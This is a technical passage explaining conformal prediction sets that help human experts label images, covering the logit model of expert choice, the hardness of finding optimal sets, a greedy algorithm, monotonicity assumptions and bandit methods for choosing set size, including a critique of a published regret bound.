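In a hypothetical group of cases that the classifier cannot distinguish, the true label is 1 in 40% of cases, 2 in 35% and 3 in 25%. The classifier's scores are exactly these probabilities, so it is as good as it can be. The expert has additional information, but it helps only when the true label is 2 or 3. In those cases, the expert gives the correct label 60% of the time and says 1 the other 40%. When the true label is 1, the expert guesses, giving each label a third of the time.

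The logit formula gives the share of all cases in which the expert would be right with each set:

| Set | Right, truth is 1 | Right, truth is 2 | Right, truth is 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| {1, 2} | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The best conformal set contains all three labels and gives an accuracy of 0.49, the same as the expert alone, so a conformal predictor can't help in these cases. The set {2, 3} gives 0.60, but no choice of α produces it, because it leaves out the label that the classifier ranks first.

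Leaving out label 1 makes the expert wrong whenever 1 is the truth. The expert was getting only a third of those cases right, so the loss is 13 points. But the expert no longer mistakes 2 or 3 for 1, and so is right whenever either is the truth, a gain of 24 points. A good set should therefore leave out a label that this expert tends to confuse with the truth, even if the classifier ranks it high.

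Straitouri and colleagues had already considered a predictor with two thresholds, which removes labels with very high classifier scores as well as those with low ones. It could produce {2, 3} here. But the thresholds are the same for every case, so a rule that removes a label with a score of 0.40 also removes one with a score of 0.99. Straitouri and colleagues suggest this predictor only for classifiers that aren't very accurate, and it still doesn't account for which labels the expert confuses.

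### Finding the best set is hard in general

Since no single threshold will do, an alternative is to search through all possible sets for each case. A computer can check the 65,535 non-empty sets that 16 labels allow, but the number roughly doubles with each additional label. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard. If a method could always find it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of labels, every problem in the class NP could also be solved in polynomial time, including many for which nobody knows such a method.

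The proof turns a well-known hard problem, finding a clique, into the problem of finding a prediction set. A clique is a group within a network whose members are all linked to each other, such as people who all know each other. To turn the network into a labelling task, the proof treats each member as a label and makes all labels equally likely. The expert never confuses two linked labels, but is equally likely to give the true label or any label not linked to it.

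The expert never makes a mistake within a clique, so a set that forms a clique of k out of L labels gives an accuracy of k/L, which is how often it contains the true label. If a set isn't a clique, the designer can remove the label that the expert confuses with the most others. This never reduces accuracy, because the expert's gains on the remaining labels at least make up for the loss of that one. Repeating the step eventually leaves a clique, so the largest clique gives the highest possible accuracy. Anyone who could quickly find the best prediction set could therefore quickly find the largest clique.

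Finding a set that is nearly the best is also hard. If the classifier's scores are correct probabilities, showing only its top label guarantees at least 1/L of the best possible accuracy, because the most likely of L labels has a probability of at least 1/L. De Toni and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee a substantially larger fraction for every task, unless all NP problems have fast solutions.

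Retailers face a similar problem when they choose which products to offer to customers with different tastes. *Assortment Optimization under the Sequential Multinomial Logit Model* (2017) mentions a proof that this problem is NP-hard even with only two classes of customers. De Toni and colleagues compare labels to products, the true label to the type of customer, and accuracy to revenue. A shop that knows a customer's type can adapt its offer, but a support system can't adapt the set to the true label, because that is what the expert is trying to find out.

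These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every possible pattern of confusions, but real experts' confusions may be much easier to handle. The results matter little with ten or 16 labels, because a computer can try every set, but they matter more for tasks with a large catalogue of labels, such as the clinical text annotation mentioned earlier.

### A greedy algorithm

De Toni and colleagues therefore propose a fast method without a guarantee of finding the best set. For each case, it estimates the accuracy of a set S as

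estimated accuracy = the sum over all labels y in S of f_y(x) × C(y, y) / (the sum of C(y, y′) over all labels y′ in S)

Here f_y(x) is the classifier's score for label y, which represents the probability that y is the true label. The rest is the logit formula. The table for the three-label example comes from the same calculation. The algorithm then builds sets as follows.

1. Rank the labels by the classifier's score.
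2. In round k, consider only the top k labels and start with an empty set.
3. Add whichever of these labels increases the estimated accuracy most, or reduces it least. Repeat until all k are in the set.
4. Do this for every k from 1 to L, and return the set with the highest estimate among all those built along the way.

Round k ends with the set of the top k labels, which is also the conformal set of that size. The algorithm therefore evaluates every non-empty conformal set, and the set it returns has an estimate at least as high as any of theirs. This holds for every conformal score that ranks labels in the same order as the classifier. The running time grows at most with the fourth power of the number of labels.

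The algorithm can still miss the best set, as it does in the three-label example. In each round, it starts with label 1, because {1} gives 0.40 and no other single label gives more. In round 3, it then adds label 2, which gives 0.41, and label 3, which gives 0.49. It never removes a label, so it never tries {2, 3}. It returns the full list, as the best conformal predictor does.

Greedy methods are often guaranteed to get close to the best solution, but the usual guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that adding a label helps less the more labels the set already contains. Accuracy doesn't follow that pattern here. Adding label 3 to {1} reduces accuracy from 0.40 to 0.35, but adding it to {1, 2} increases accuracy from 0.41 to 0.49.

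The guarantee that the greedy set is at least as good as a conformal set also applies to estimated accuracy. It holds for real accuracy only if the classifier's scores are correct probabilities and the logit model describes the expert. A conformal predictor can reach its target coverage without meeting either condition. De Toni and colleagues first used calibration data to correct the classifier's scores.

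### How much does the greedy algorithm gain?

On artificial tasks, the greedy algorithm helped most when the expert was weak. In one task with ten labels, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.9 and the simulated expert had an accuracy of 0.45 alone. The expert's accuracy rose to 0.896 with the best of four kinds of conformal predictor, which was no better than the classifier alone, and to 0.936 with the greedy sets. The greedy algorithm's advantage also grew with the number of labels. For the weakest expert and a classifier with an accuracy of 0.7, it was about 5 percentage points with ten labels and 9 with 50.

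De Toni and colleagues then checked whether the sets differed in the way the three-label example suggests. For several labels, they counted how often a set contained both the true label and the one the expert most often confused with it. In one setting, the greedy algorithm's sets contained both labels two to three times less often, even though they were larger overall.

Higher accuracy didn't always come with higher coverage. In the hardest ten-label task, which paired a classifier of 0.3 accuracy with the strongest expert, the standard conformal sets contained the true label 64% of the time and the greedy sets only 50%, but the expert's accuracy was 0.340 with the conformal sets and 0.364 with the greedy ones. Choosing between the methods by coverage would therefore have led to lower accuracy. However, the greedy algorithm doesn't let the designer control how often the set makes a correct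 answer impossible by excluding the true label, as α does in a conformal predictor.

For a test with real images, De Toni and colleagues used ImageNet16H, which contains 1,200 photographs in 16 classes. Each photograph comes in four versions with increasing visual noise, and about six people have labelled each version. The table shows average accuracy over ten random splits of the photographs, using the best conformal predictor at each noise level:

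| | Noise 80 | Noise 95 | Noise 110 | Noise 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.900 | 0.859 | 0.771 | 0.603 |
| Classifier alone | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.857 | 0.792 |
| Best conformal sets | 0.957 | 0.946 | 0.919 | 0.860 |
| Greedy sets | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.874 |

Most of the improvement comes from using sets at all. At noise level 110, conformal sets add six points to the classifier's accuracy and the greedy algorithm adds another 0.6, or between two and three of the 400 test photographs. That extra gain is no larger than the standard deviation of either method's accuracy across the splits. At noise level 125, where people struggle most, the greedy algorithm's gain over conformal sets is 1.4 points. The greedy algorithm matched an exhaustive search through all sets at every noise level, so its failure in the three-label example is not a practical problem here.

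These experts were simulated too. De Toni and colleagues built a confusion matrix from people's unaided labels and generated the "expert's" answers from the logit model, the very model that the greedy algorithm assumes. The algorithm even had the exact matrix that produced the answers. (The conformal predictors had an advantage of their own, because the comparison used the α that turned out best on the test photographs.)

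With a real expert, the matrix would have to be estimated, and some of its entries would be inaccurate. The 800 calibration photographs come with about 4,800 human labels. At noise level 110, roughly 1,100 of these are wrong, spread over 240 cells, one for each way of mistaking one class for another. That is fewer than five per cell on average. The search for α is fairly robust to the resulting estimation errors because it uses the whole matrix to choose a single number. The greedy algorithm is more sensitive to them because it uses individual entries to decide which labels an expert may choose for a particular picture.

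### Does the model describe real people?

Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, build on the same model but consider a team of experts who must each choose from the same prediction set. For each case, their algorithm uses the experts' initial answers and confusion matrices to decide whose answers to count, and it excludes anyone whose initial answer is outside the set. It did better than choosing experts at random, but this was again in simulations with CIFAR-10H and ImageNet16H. The method also assumes that the experts' answers are independent, which is doubtful for pictures that are hard for everyone.

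Models other than the logit are also plausible. Hullman and colleagues argue that theory doesn't determine how a decision-maker should best use a conformal set, and they describe several strategies. But the basic benefit of a shortlist doesn't depend on the logit formula. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) uses a model in which the human and the algorithm each rank all the items, with random errors, and the human picks their favourite among the items the algorithm presents. The paper proves that if the human and the algorithm are equally accurate and the human's ranking isn't influenced by the algorithm's, presenting exactly two items makes the human more likely to pick the best one than either would be alone.

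Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected real participants' answers for every set that a conformal predictor could produce from one calibration set, using the ImageNet16H photographs at noise level 110. De Toni and colleagues used these answers to check the logit model's predictions directly. The model tended to overestimate people's accuracy, but its predictions followed the same general trend as the real results when α changed.

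If the model overestimated accuracy by the same amount at every α, the search would still pick the right one. But in Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment, participants were less accurate with the α picked by the model-based search than with one picked by an online method. The online method learned α from people's answers to actual prediction sets, without a model of the expert. These studies include no comparable test of the greedy algorithm, and De Toni and colleagues warn that its sets may do worse if real experts don't choose as the model assumes.

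## Does a smaller set that contains the right answer always help?

Under the logit formula, a smaller set that contains the right answer always helps. Removing a wrong label shrinks the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged, so the predicted chance of a correct answer rises. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez dropped the formula, with its doubtful claim about odds, but kept this implication as an assumption. It lets an algorithm infer from one answer how the same expert would have done with other sets, which speeds up learning. Later work also uses it to measure harm. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez set up a causal model to state the assumption exactly.

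### How the model describes an answer

A structural causal model is a set of equations that compute each quantity from its causes. This one has three steps.

1. A random draw v determines the case, meaning both what the classifier sees, x = f_X(v), and the true label, y = f_Y(v).
2. The conformal predictor uses x and α to produce the prediction set S.
3. The expert gives the answer f(u, v, S), where u stands for the expert's individual traits.

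The variables u and v are drawn independently of each other and of α. Together, u, v and S determine the expert's answer, so u must include even passing states such as the expert's attentiveness. The answer this expert would have given with a different set is therefore the one determined by the same u and v and the new S.

The model puts almost no restriction on how people choose, but it assumes that α affects the answer only through the set. If two values of α both give {cat, dog} for a picture, the expert must answer the same way under both. This is reasonable when experts see only the set, but doubtful when they are also told the coverage rate, as participants were in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), or when weeks of small sets have changed how carefully they read.

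### Two versions of the assumption

Interventional monotonicity is a claim about averages. Take any case and two sets that the conformal predictor can produce for it, S and a larger set S′ that includes all of S. If both contain the true label, then

P(correct | x, do(S)) ≥ P(correct | x, do(S′))

Here do(S) means the designer shows S regardless of what the system would normally show. The probability is over experts and over cases the classifier can't distinguish from x.

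Counterfactual monotonicity is the same claim for every single answer. For all u and v,

1[f(u, v, S) = y] ≥ 1[f(u, v, S′) = y]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. So an expert who would pick "dog" from {cat, dog, bear} would also pick it from {cat, dog}, and an expert who gets {cat, dog} wrong would have got {cat, dog, bear} wrong too.

Counterfactual monotonicity implies interventional monotonicity. Averaging each side over u and v turns it into a probability, and an inequality that holds for everyone also holds on average. The reverse doesn't follow. Suppose Ann and Ben look at the dog picture:

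| | {cat, dog, bear} | {cat, dog} |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | right | wrong |
| Ben | wrong | right |

One of the two answers is correct with either set, so interventional monotonicity holds with equality. Counterfactual monotonicity fails because Ann answers correctly with the larger set but incorrectly with the smaller one.

To find out whether the choice of list changes whether Ann is right, a researcher would need her answer with each list. But once she has studied the picture with one list, her second answer depends on the first, so an experiment can only give different lists to different people. It would find that half of the people are right with each list, which would also be the result if Ann were right with both lists and Ben wrong with both.

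*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives limits on what can be learned from such an experiment. Let a be the share of people who are right with the longer list and b the share who are right with the shorter one. The share who would be right with the longer list but wrong with the shorter one is at least a − b (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. For Ann and Ben's figures, this share could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. If accuracy rises from 75% to 90% when the list shrinks, it is between 0 and 10%.

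An experiment can therefore refute counterfactual monotonicity, by finding that people do worse with the smaller set, but it normally can't confirm the assumption. The exception is when the smaller set contains only the true label. In a strict system everyone then answers correctly, so b is 1 and no violation is possible. The assumption is in doubt only when both sets have at least two labels.

Whether counterfactual monotonicity holds there depends on how people choose. It holds exactly if an expert looking at a picture has a fixed ranking of all the labels and picks the highest one available, because the top label in a long list is also the top label in any part of that list that includes it. Someone who guesses afresh each time often violates it. They are right a third of the time with three labels and half the time with two, so one time in six they would be right with three and wrong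 with two. Someone with a fixed but random ranking would be just as accurate but would never violate it.

### Accuracy by set size

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested interventional monotonicity on crowdworkers' answers to the noisy ImageNet16H pictures, using only sets that contained the true label. The assumption concerns each individual case, but they had only about ten answers for each pair of picture and set, too few to estimate accuracy reliably for single pictures. They sorted the pictures into five equal groups by how often the crowdworkers got them right, and split the crowdworkers into a more accurate and a less accurate half.

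On pictures of medium or greater difficulty, participants were more accurate with smaller sets, and this was true of both halves. On the easy pictures, participants were almost always right, so set size made little difference. Straitouri and colleagues later repeated the check on the same data, separately for some of the true labels, and reached the same conclusion.

This is good evidence, but the large and small sets being compared don't come from quite the same pictures. If the classifier ranks the correct label fifth for a picture, every set that contains that label has at least five labels, so the picture counts only towards the average for large sets. Pictures that mislead a classifier may well mislead people too. Sorting the pictures into five groups by difficulty reduces this problem, but the groups are coarse. Comparing each picture's larger sets only with its own smaller sets would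 remove the problem.

Chance also explains part of the effect, since a person with no idea is more likely to guess right among two labels than among five. Exam scores give a sense of how much this matters. In *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task*, test takers got 57% of questions right with four options and 54% with five, as we would expect if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest blindly. In *Decreasing the options' number in multiple choice questions*, final-year medical students scored 75% with three options and 70% with five. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but blind guessing would again produce exactly that gap. Removing a label with a conformal predictor may help less than this, because it removes the labels the classifier ranks as least plausible, and people may never have considered those.

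### What if set size made no difference?

Researchers can't count the violations of counterfactual monotonicity in real data, so they can't add a known number of them and measure the effect. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez instead weakened interventional monotonicity, reasoning that this must weaken the counterfactual version too. For each picture in a random share of the pictures, they took all the answers participants had given from sets containing the true label and shuffled the "right" and "wrong" marks among them. This made an answer from a large set as likely to count as right as an answer from a small one.

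They then ran two algorithms that rely on counterfactual monotonicity to learn α from people's answers. As they shuffled more pictures, the learned α gradually fell further behind the best one. Even with every picture shuffled, one of the algorithms, counterfactual UCB1, found an α that gave a success probability only 3.8% below the best.

The shuffling test is harsher than reality in one respect, because it makes some people "fail" with a set that contains only the right answer. But shuffling only makes set size irrelevant. It doesn't make longer lists better than shorter ones, as they would be if, say, doctors regularly missed a diagnosis unless a related one was listed next to it. In that situation, an algorithm that assumed shorter lists were better would make the same mistake in case after case, and the test doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost. The 3.8% isn't negligible either,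 since the whole advantage of conformal sets over the classifier was about six points in De Toni and colleagues' simulations with the same photographs.

### Does research on choice support the assumption?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez drew the assumption from studies of how people choose among many options. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work on "choice overload". In the best-known experiment, shoppers at a supermarket stall were offered either 24 jams or six. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, students who chose an essay topic from six options wrote better essays than those who chose from 30.

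These findings support the claim only indirectly. Choosing a jam has no correct answer, and most of the studies measure satisfaction, regret or whether people choose at all. Misuraca and colleagues stress that overload occurs only under certain conditions. It disappeared in one experiment when the products carried well-known brand names, and a clearly superior option makes a large selection easier to handle. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* cites more relevant evidence that people choose more randomly when they have more options, which can make them less accurate.

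In the trial reported in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, doctors who saw several alternatives to a patient's current treatment were more likely to switch to an appropriate one. This is a reason to doubt that more options always keep doctors from acting. But it doesn't test monotonicity, because the alternatives were all appropriate, whereas any label added to a set that already contains the truth is wrong.

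Decoys are a more direct threat. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) describes regularity, an axiom of choice theory under which adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one that was already there. Interventional monotonicity is regularity applied to the true label. Since the 1980s, experiments have found that people violate regularity when the added option is a decoy, an option clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other.

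Suppose an expert can't decide between "cat" and "dog", and the set also contains "wolf". The animal is clearly more like a dog than a wolf, while "wolf" and "cat" are hard to compare. The expert may choose "dog" because it is clearly a better answer than "wolf", which is harder to say of "cat". If a smaller set drops "wolf", the expert may go back to hesitating, or choose "cat".

Evidence that this happens in visual judgments is mixed. Rath and colleagues found a decoy effect when people compared star-like shapes for which the decoy was clearly worse than only one of the others. They found no effect on average with rectangles in the same layout. The two main options also have to be close in value. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) had people choose between gambles worth 8 to 17 points on average. A decoy shifted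 choices when the two main gambles were equal or three points apart, but had no significant effect when they were six or nine points apart.

The effect can also be small. In *Attraction to similar options*, participants chose the option favoured by the decoy 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. A shift of two points will seldom outweigh the benefit of removing a wrong label, so decoys probably don't violate interventional monotonicity in most tasks. They are more likely to violate counterfactual monotonicity, because their effect varies between people. Individual participants in that study ranged from 38% to 68%, and of the seven who differed reliably from 50%, two chose the favoured option less often. The same extra option thus helps some people and hurts others, as with Ann and Ben, even though the average effect is small.

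### What a longer list can reveal

The list of labels in a prediction set is itself information, a feature specific to these sets that research on shopping and gambles leaves out. Hullman and colleagues describe an "associative" strategy, in which people treat labels similar to those in the set as more likely. People can apply the same reasoning to the labels within the set. If a picture is almost too blurred to read and the set is {dog, wolf, fox, cat}, the list suggests some kind of canine. Shrinking the set to {dog, cat} removes two wrong answers, but it also removes that hint.

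The size of a set is also informative. Cresswell and colleagues found that participants who saw no sets did worse on the cases for which the model produced larger ones, so a large set is a reasonable sign that a case is hard for people too. They suggest that people could use set size to decide where to concentrate. An expert who relies on it might look less carefully at the same picture when the set is small.

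Their data also include a direct comparison of set sizes. Participants sorted Reddit comments into ten emotions with the help of conformal sets, which they were free to ignore. One group's sets averaged 2.49 labels, while another group's, produced by a less efficient procedure, averaged 2.77. Accuracy was 59.1% with the smaller sets and 56.9% with the larger ones. With 50 people in each group, this difference could easily be chance. For sets of the same size, both groups did about equally well. The overall difference arose because the less efficient procedure produced fewer single-label sets.

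*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) appears to contain a counterexample. Its 600 participants labelled photographs from 1,000 categories, and they too could ignore the set. On hard but undistorted photographs, those who saw sets were right 74% of the time when the sets were small (about eight labels) and 53% when they were large (about 51). On hard photographs that the researchers had also blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, larger sets didn't reduce accuracy:

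| Hard, distorted photographs | No help | With prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (about 30 labels) | 24% | 45% |
| Larger sets (about 91 labels) | 52% | 51% |

However, the two rows are different photographs, and the "no help" column shows that people found the ones with larger sets much easier. The smaller sets added 21 points and the larger ones added nothing, as we would expect if shorter lists help more. With the larger sets, participants' answers were slightly closer to the truth in a hierarchy of categories (3.4 steps away on average, against 4.2). This may mean that long lists contain useful hints, and the researchers speculate that people searched them for clues, but the difference between the photographs could also explain the result.

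Neither experiment gave different people larger and smaller sets for the same picture and made them choose from the set, as Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did. Their task also favoured the assumption, because most of its 16 broad categories, which merge 207 finer ones, give few clues about each other, as with ovens, clocks and boats. The assumption is least safe where the labels are closely related, as with skin diseases or bird species, because a wrong label can serve as a hint or a decoy, and the choice is often close. It is also less safe where experts have learned to treat a long list as a warning. Both risks arise in medicine, where a shorter list might also keep a doctor from ordering a useful test. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out dangerous conditions. A doctor who sees such a condition on the list may order a test for it,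 and the result may point to the right diagnosis.

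## How does online learning find the best set size with fewer mistakes?

A designer who doesn't trust the logit model can try different values of α on real cases and keep the one with which experts do best. But experts make avoidable mistakes when the designer tries a poor value. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez try to reduce these mistakes by using counterfactual monotonicity to learn more from each answer.

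### Each α as an arm

Online learning treats the search for the best set size as a multi-armed bandit problem, a standard problem in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. The gambler can learn a machine's odds only by playing it, but every coin spent on a bad machine is wasted. The gambler therefore has to divide the coins between trying out machines and playing the one that looks best so far.

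Each of the m useful values of α is an arm. In each round, a new case arrives, the algorithm picks an α, and an expert chooses a label from the resulting prediction set. The reward is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, so the average reward of an arm is the success probability at that α. Because a different expert may answer in each round, the algorithm learns the best α for the group rather than for each expert.

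Regret measures what the learning costs. After T rounds it is

regret = T × (success probability at the best α) − (sum of the success probabilities at the values of α used)

For example, suppose experts are right 87% of the time with the best α and 80% of the time with another. If the algorithm uses the second α for 100 rounds, those rounds add 7 to the regret.

### Two standard algorithms

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) covers two well-known algorithms for this problem, both from 2002. The first is successive elimination.

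1. Use each remaining α once, on a different case each time.
2. For each α, compute the average reward so far and put a confidence interval around it.
3. Drop every α whose whole interval lies below the interval of some other α.
4. Repeat until one α is left or the rounds run out.

The confidence interval extends on each side of the average by the confidence radius, which is √(2 log T / n) for an α with n recorded results, where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose T is 10,000 and two values of α have 1,000 results each, with averages of 0.85 and 0.55. The radius is 0.136, so the intervals run from 0.714 to 0.986 and from 0.414 to 0.686. They don't overlap, so the algorithm drops the second α.

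The other algorithm, UCB1, never drops an α. In each round it uses the α whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. That may be an α that has done well, or one with so few results that its interval is still wide. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) notes that the two algorithms are similar because both use confidence intervals to decide what to try next.

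Both are slow when there are many arms. With 120 values of α, successive elimination needs 120 answers to add one result for each value, and most of those answers come from experts using an α that isn't the best.

### What one answer reveals

Counterfactual successive elimination gets a result for every α from far fewer answers. Suppose there are seven values of α, from 0.1 to 0.7, and the next picture shows a dog. The sets for 0.1 to 0.4 contain "dog" and the sets for 0.5 to 0.7 don't. The algorithm starts with the median, 0.4, which gives the set {cat, dog}. After the expert has answered, the algorithm learns the true label and works out what would have happened with the other sets:

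| α | Expert answers "dog" | Expert answers "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 (larger sets) | unknown | wrong |
| 0.4 (the set shown) | right | wrong |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 (no "dog" in the set) | wrong | wrong |

The bottom row needs no assumption about people because, in a strict system, nobody can choose "dog" from a set that omits it. The top right cell relies on counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that an expert who missed the dog in a list of two would also have missed it in a longer list. The top left cell remains unknown because an expert who finds the dog among two labels might not find it among four.

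A correct answer therefore settles four values of α, and a wrong one settles all seven. If the set for 0.5 had also contained "dog", a correct answer at 0.4 would have counted as a success for 0.5 too, but a wrong answer would have left 0.5 open, because the expert might have answered correctly from the shorter list. If the set for 0.4 had omitted "dog", the expert would have been wrong at 0.4 and every larger value, and the smaller values could have remained open. One answer always settles at least about half of the values.

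Suppose the expert answered "dog", so 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 still need a result. The algorithm takes a new case, uses the median of these three, 0.2, and applies the same rule. That leaves at most one value, which a third answer resolves. Three answers therefore give every α a result, whereas standard successive elimination would have needed seven.

This is binary search, so the number of steps grows with the base-2 logarithm of m. With 120 values, the number left to resolve falls to at most 60, 30, 15, 7, 3, 1 and then 0, so seven answers are enough. Once every α has a new result, the algorithm updates the averages, drops the values that are clearly worse, and begins another pass.

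### The regret bound

For standard successive elimination and UCB1, the expected regret after t of the T rounds is at most of the order of

√(m t log T)

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez state a theorem that the counterfactual version lowers this to

√(t log m log T)

The abstract calls this an "exponential improvement in regret". "Exponential" refers to the number of arms, not to time. The first bound contains m where the second contains log m, so increasing the number of values from 120 to 240 doubles the factor in the first bound but adds only one answer per pass to the factor in the second. Both bounds grow with the square root of t, so with either algorithm, halving the bound on the average loss per answer takes four times as many answers.

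For m = 120 and seven answers per pass, the improvement is a factor of √(120/7), or about four. Over 1,080 rounds, the length of the experiment described below, the formulas give about 950 lost answers without the improvement and 230 with it. Both bounds leave out constant factors, so these figures don't predict actual losses, but a bound of 950 lost answers in 1,080 rounds would be too weak to be useful.

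A designer could also get much of this improvement by trying only ten well-spaced values of α. The standard bound for ten arms is only about 20% higher than the counterfactual bound for 120. But the best of the ten may be slightly worse than the best of all 120.

### How the proof works

The proof first assumes that every average always stays within its confidence radius of the true success probability. If so, the algorithm never drops the best α. Another α can survive only while its interval overlaps the best one's. Both have the same number of results, so their radii are equal, and the other α's success probability can be at most four radii lower.

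Each pass takes at most about log m answers and gives every surviving α one result. After t answers, each survivor therefore has at least t / log m results, and its radius is at most of the order of √(log m log T / t). This radius also limits how much accuracy the experts can lose per answer, so their total loss over t answers is at most of the order of √(t log m log T).

The proof uses Hoeffding's bound to show that the averages are very likely to stay within their radii. Under this bound, the average of n independent results between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting ε to the radius makes this probability at most 2/T⁴, and summing over all arms and rounds gives at most 2m/T³. For 120 arms and 1,080 rounds, that is about one in five million, which is small enough to ignore.

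### Are the inferred results a fair sample?

Hoeffding's bound keeps an average close to its expected value, but the proof needs the average to be close to the success probability. The expected value equals the success probability if each result comes from a direct trial, as in standard successive elimination, which tries every surviving arm once per pass (*Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, 2015). In the counterfactual version, the expert's answer determines whether the algorithm infers a result or collects a new one. If the expert answers wrongly from a set that contains the truth, the algorithm counts a failure for all larger sets. If the expert answers correctly, the algorithm infers nothing about larger sets and tries them on a new case. The inferred results for larger sets are therefore all failures.

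To illustrate this with an example that isn't in the paper, suppose there are only two values of α. The larger set always contains the true label, and experts choose correctly from it 60% of the time, whether or not the smaller set also contains the true label. The smaller set contains the true label in 80% of cases, and experts are right in 70% of those, so its success probability is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, four percentage points lower than the larger set's. This is consistent with counterfactual monotonicity, since everyone who is right with the larger set may also be right with the smaller one whenever it contains the true label.

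When the number of arms is even, the published algorithm takes the higher of the two middle α values as the median, so it shows the smaller set first.

- In 24% of passes (0.8 × 0.3), the smaller set contains the truth and the expert gets it wrong. The algorithm records a failure for both sets.
- In the other 76%, it records a result for the smaller set only. It then tries the larger set on a new case, and the expert is right 60% of the time.

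The larger set's average therefore tends towards 0.24 × 0 + 0.76 × 0.60 = 0.456, not 0.60. The smaller set's own trials average 0.56, so it looks about ten points better than the larger set, although it is actually worse.

The error arises because the algorithm switches to a new case when experts are right with the smaller set. With the larger set, they would have been right on the same case 86% of the time (0.48 out of 0.56), but they are right on a new case only 60% of the time. The algorithm therefore replaces many of the cases that count in favour of the larger set, while keeping those that count against it.

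Showing the larger set first wouldn't solve the problem. The smaller set would then receive inferred successes, and its average would be about 0.66 instead of 0.56, so the worse set would again look better.

The printed pseudocode differs slightly from the description in the text and gives an even lower figure. When the set shown omits the truth, the pseudocode records the failures but doesn't cross any α off the list for that pass, so it shows the smaller set again on the next case. It moves on only after a case in which the smaller set contains the truth. Experts get 30% of those cases wrong, so the larger set's average becomes 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. (In the dog example, the pseudocode also fails to cross off 0.5 to 0.7 after the answer "cat", although it has recorded a failure for each of them.)

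So the proof applies Hoeffding's bound to averages that converge to the wrong value. In a short run this may do no harm, because the confidence intervals are too wide for the algorithm to drop either set. But in a run of 100,000 rounds, the algorithm would typically drop the larger set within about 15,000 answers. It would then lose four correct answers per hundred for the rest of the run, and regret would grow in proportion to t. The theorem's regret bound therefore can't hold in general for the algorithm as published.

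The basic idea can still be useful, because the conclusions about single answers are correct if monotonicity holds. The problem is how the algorithm averages them. A corrected version would probably need more direct trials of the larger sets, and it is unclear whether it would still need only about log m answers per pass.

### Six algorithms on real answers

The published evidence that the method works in practice comes from the ImageNet16H answers described earlier. These cover every set that any α could produce, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez could replay any algorithm on them. When an algorithm picked an α for a picture, they could use an answer that a participant had given from the set that α produces. The calibration set used 120 of the pictures, which left 1,080 for runs of 1,080 rounds.

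They compared three versions of successive elimination and the same three versions of UCB1:

| Version | What it learns from an answer |
|---|---|
| Standard | The result for the α used |
| Assumption-free | Also a failure for every α whose set omits the truth, and the same answer for every α that gives an identical set |
| Counterfactual | Also the results that follow from counterfactual monotonicity |

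Even the assumption-free versions can learn a good deal, because many of the 120 values of α must give the same set for a given picture. With 16 labels, a picture can have at most 16 different non-empty sets.

Over 30 runs of each algorithm, the ones that inferred extra results had lower regret than the standard ones, and the two counterfactual versions were clearly the best. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez show the regrets only in a graph with a logarithmic scale. The standard errors were below 0.2 lost answers. But according to the description of their code, all 30 runs used the same calibration set, so the standard errors don't reflect how much the results would change with a different one.

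The standard algorithms were easy to beat in this experiment. With 120 values of α and 1,080 rounds, standard successive elimination can try each value nine times. After nine tries, the published formula gives a confidence radius of 1.25. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no interval can fall entirely below another, so the algorithm cycles through all 120 values to the end. UCB1 can't do much better, because differences of a few points in accuracy hardly affect its choices when the intervals are this wide.

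The counterfactual version of successive elimination completes about 154 passes in the same time, which reduces the radius to 0.30. At that radius, it can drop an α only if the averages differ by more than 0.6, so it can eliminate very poor values but can't tell good ones apart. The experiment therefore covers only the early part of learning. It is also too short to reveal the problem with the proof, because in the two-arm example the algorithm would need over 5,000 results for each set before it dropped the better one.

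The comparison with the assumption-free versions is more informative about monotonicity. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez take the success of the counterfactual versions as a sign that the assumption may hold at least approximately. That is reasonable, but the assumption-free versions also have a sampling problem. They can always infer a failure when a set omits the true label, but when a set contains it, they learn the result only if the expert saw that same set. They therefore count too many failures, especially for large α, which may explain part of their disadvantage.

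### Why did UCB1 do best?

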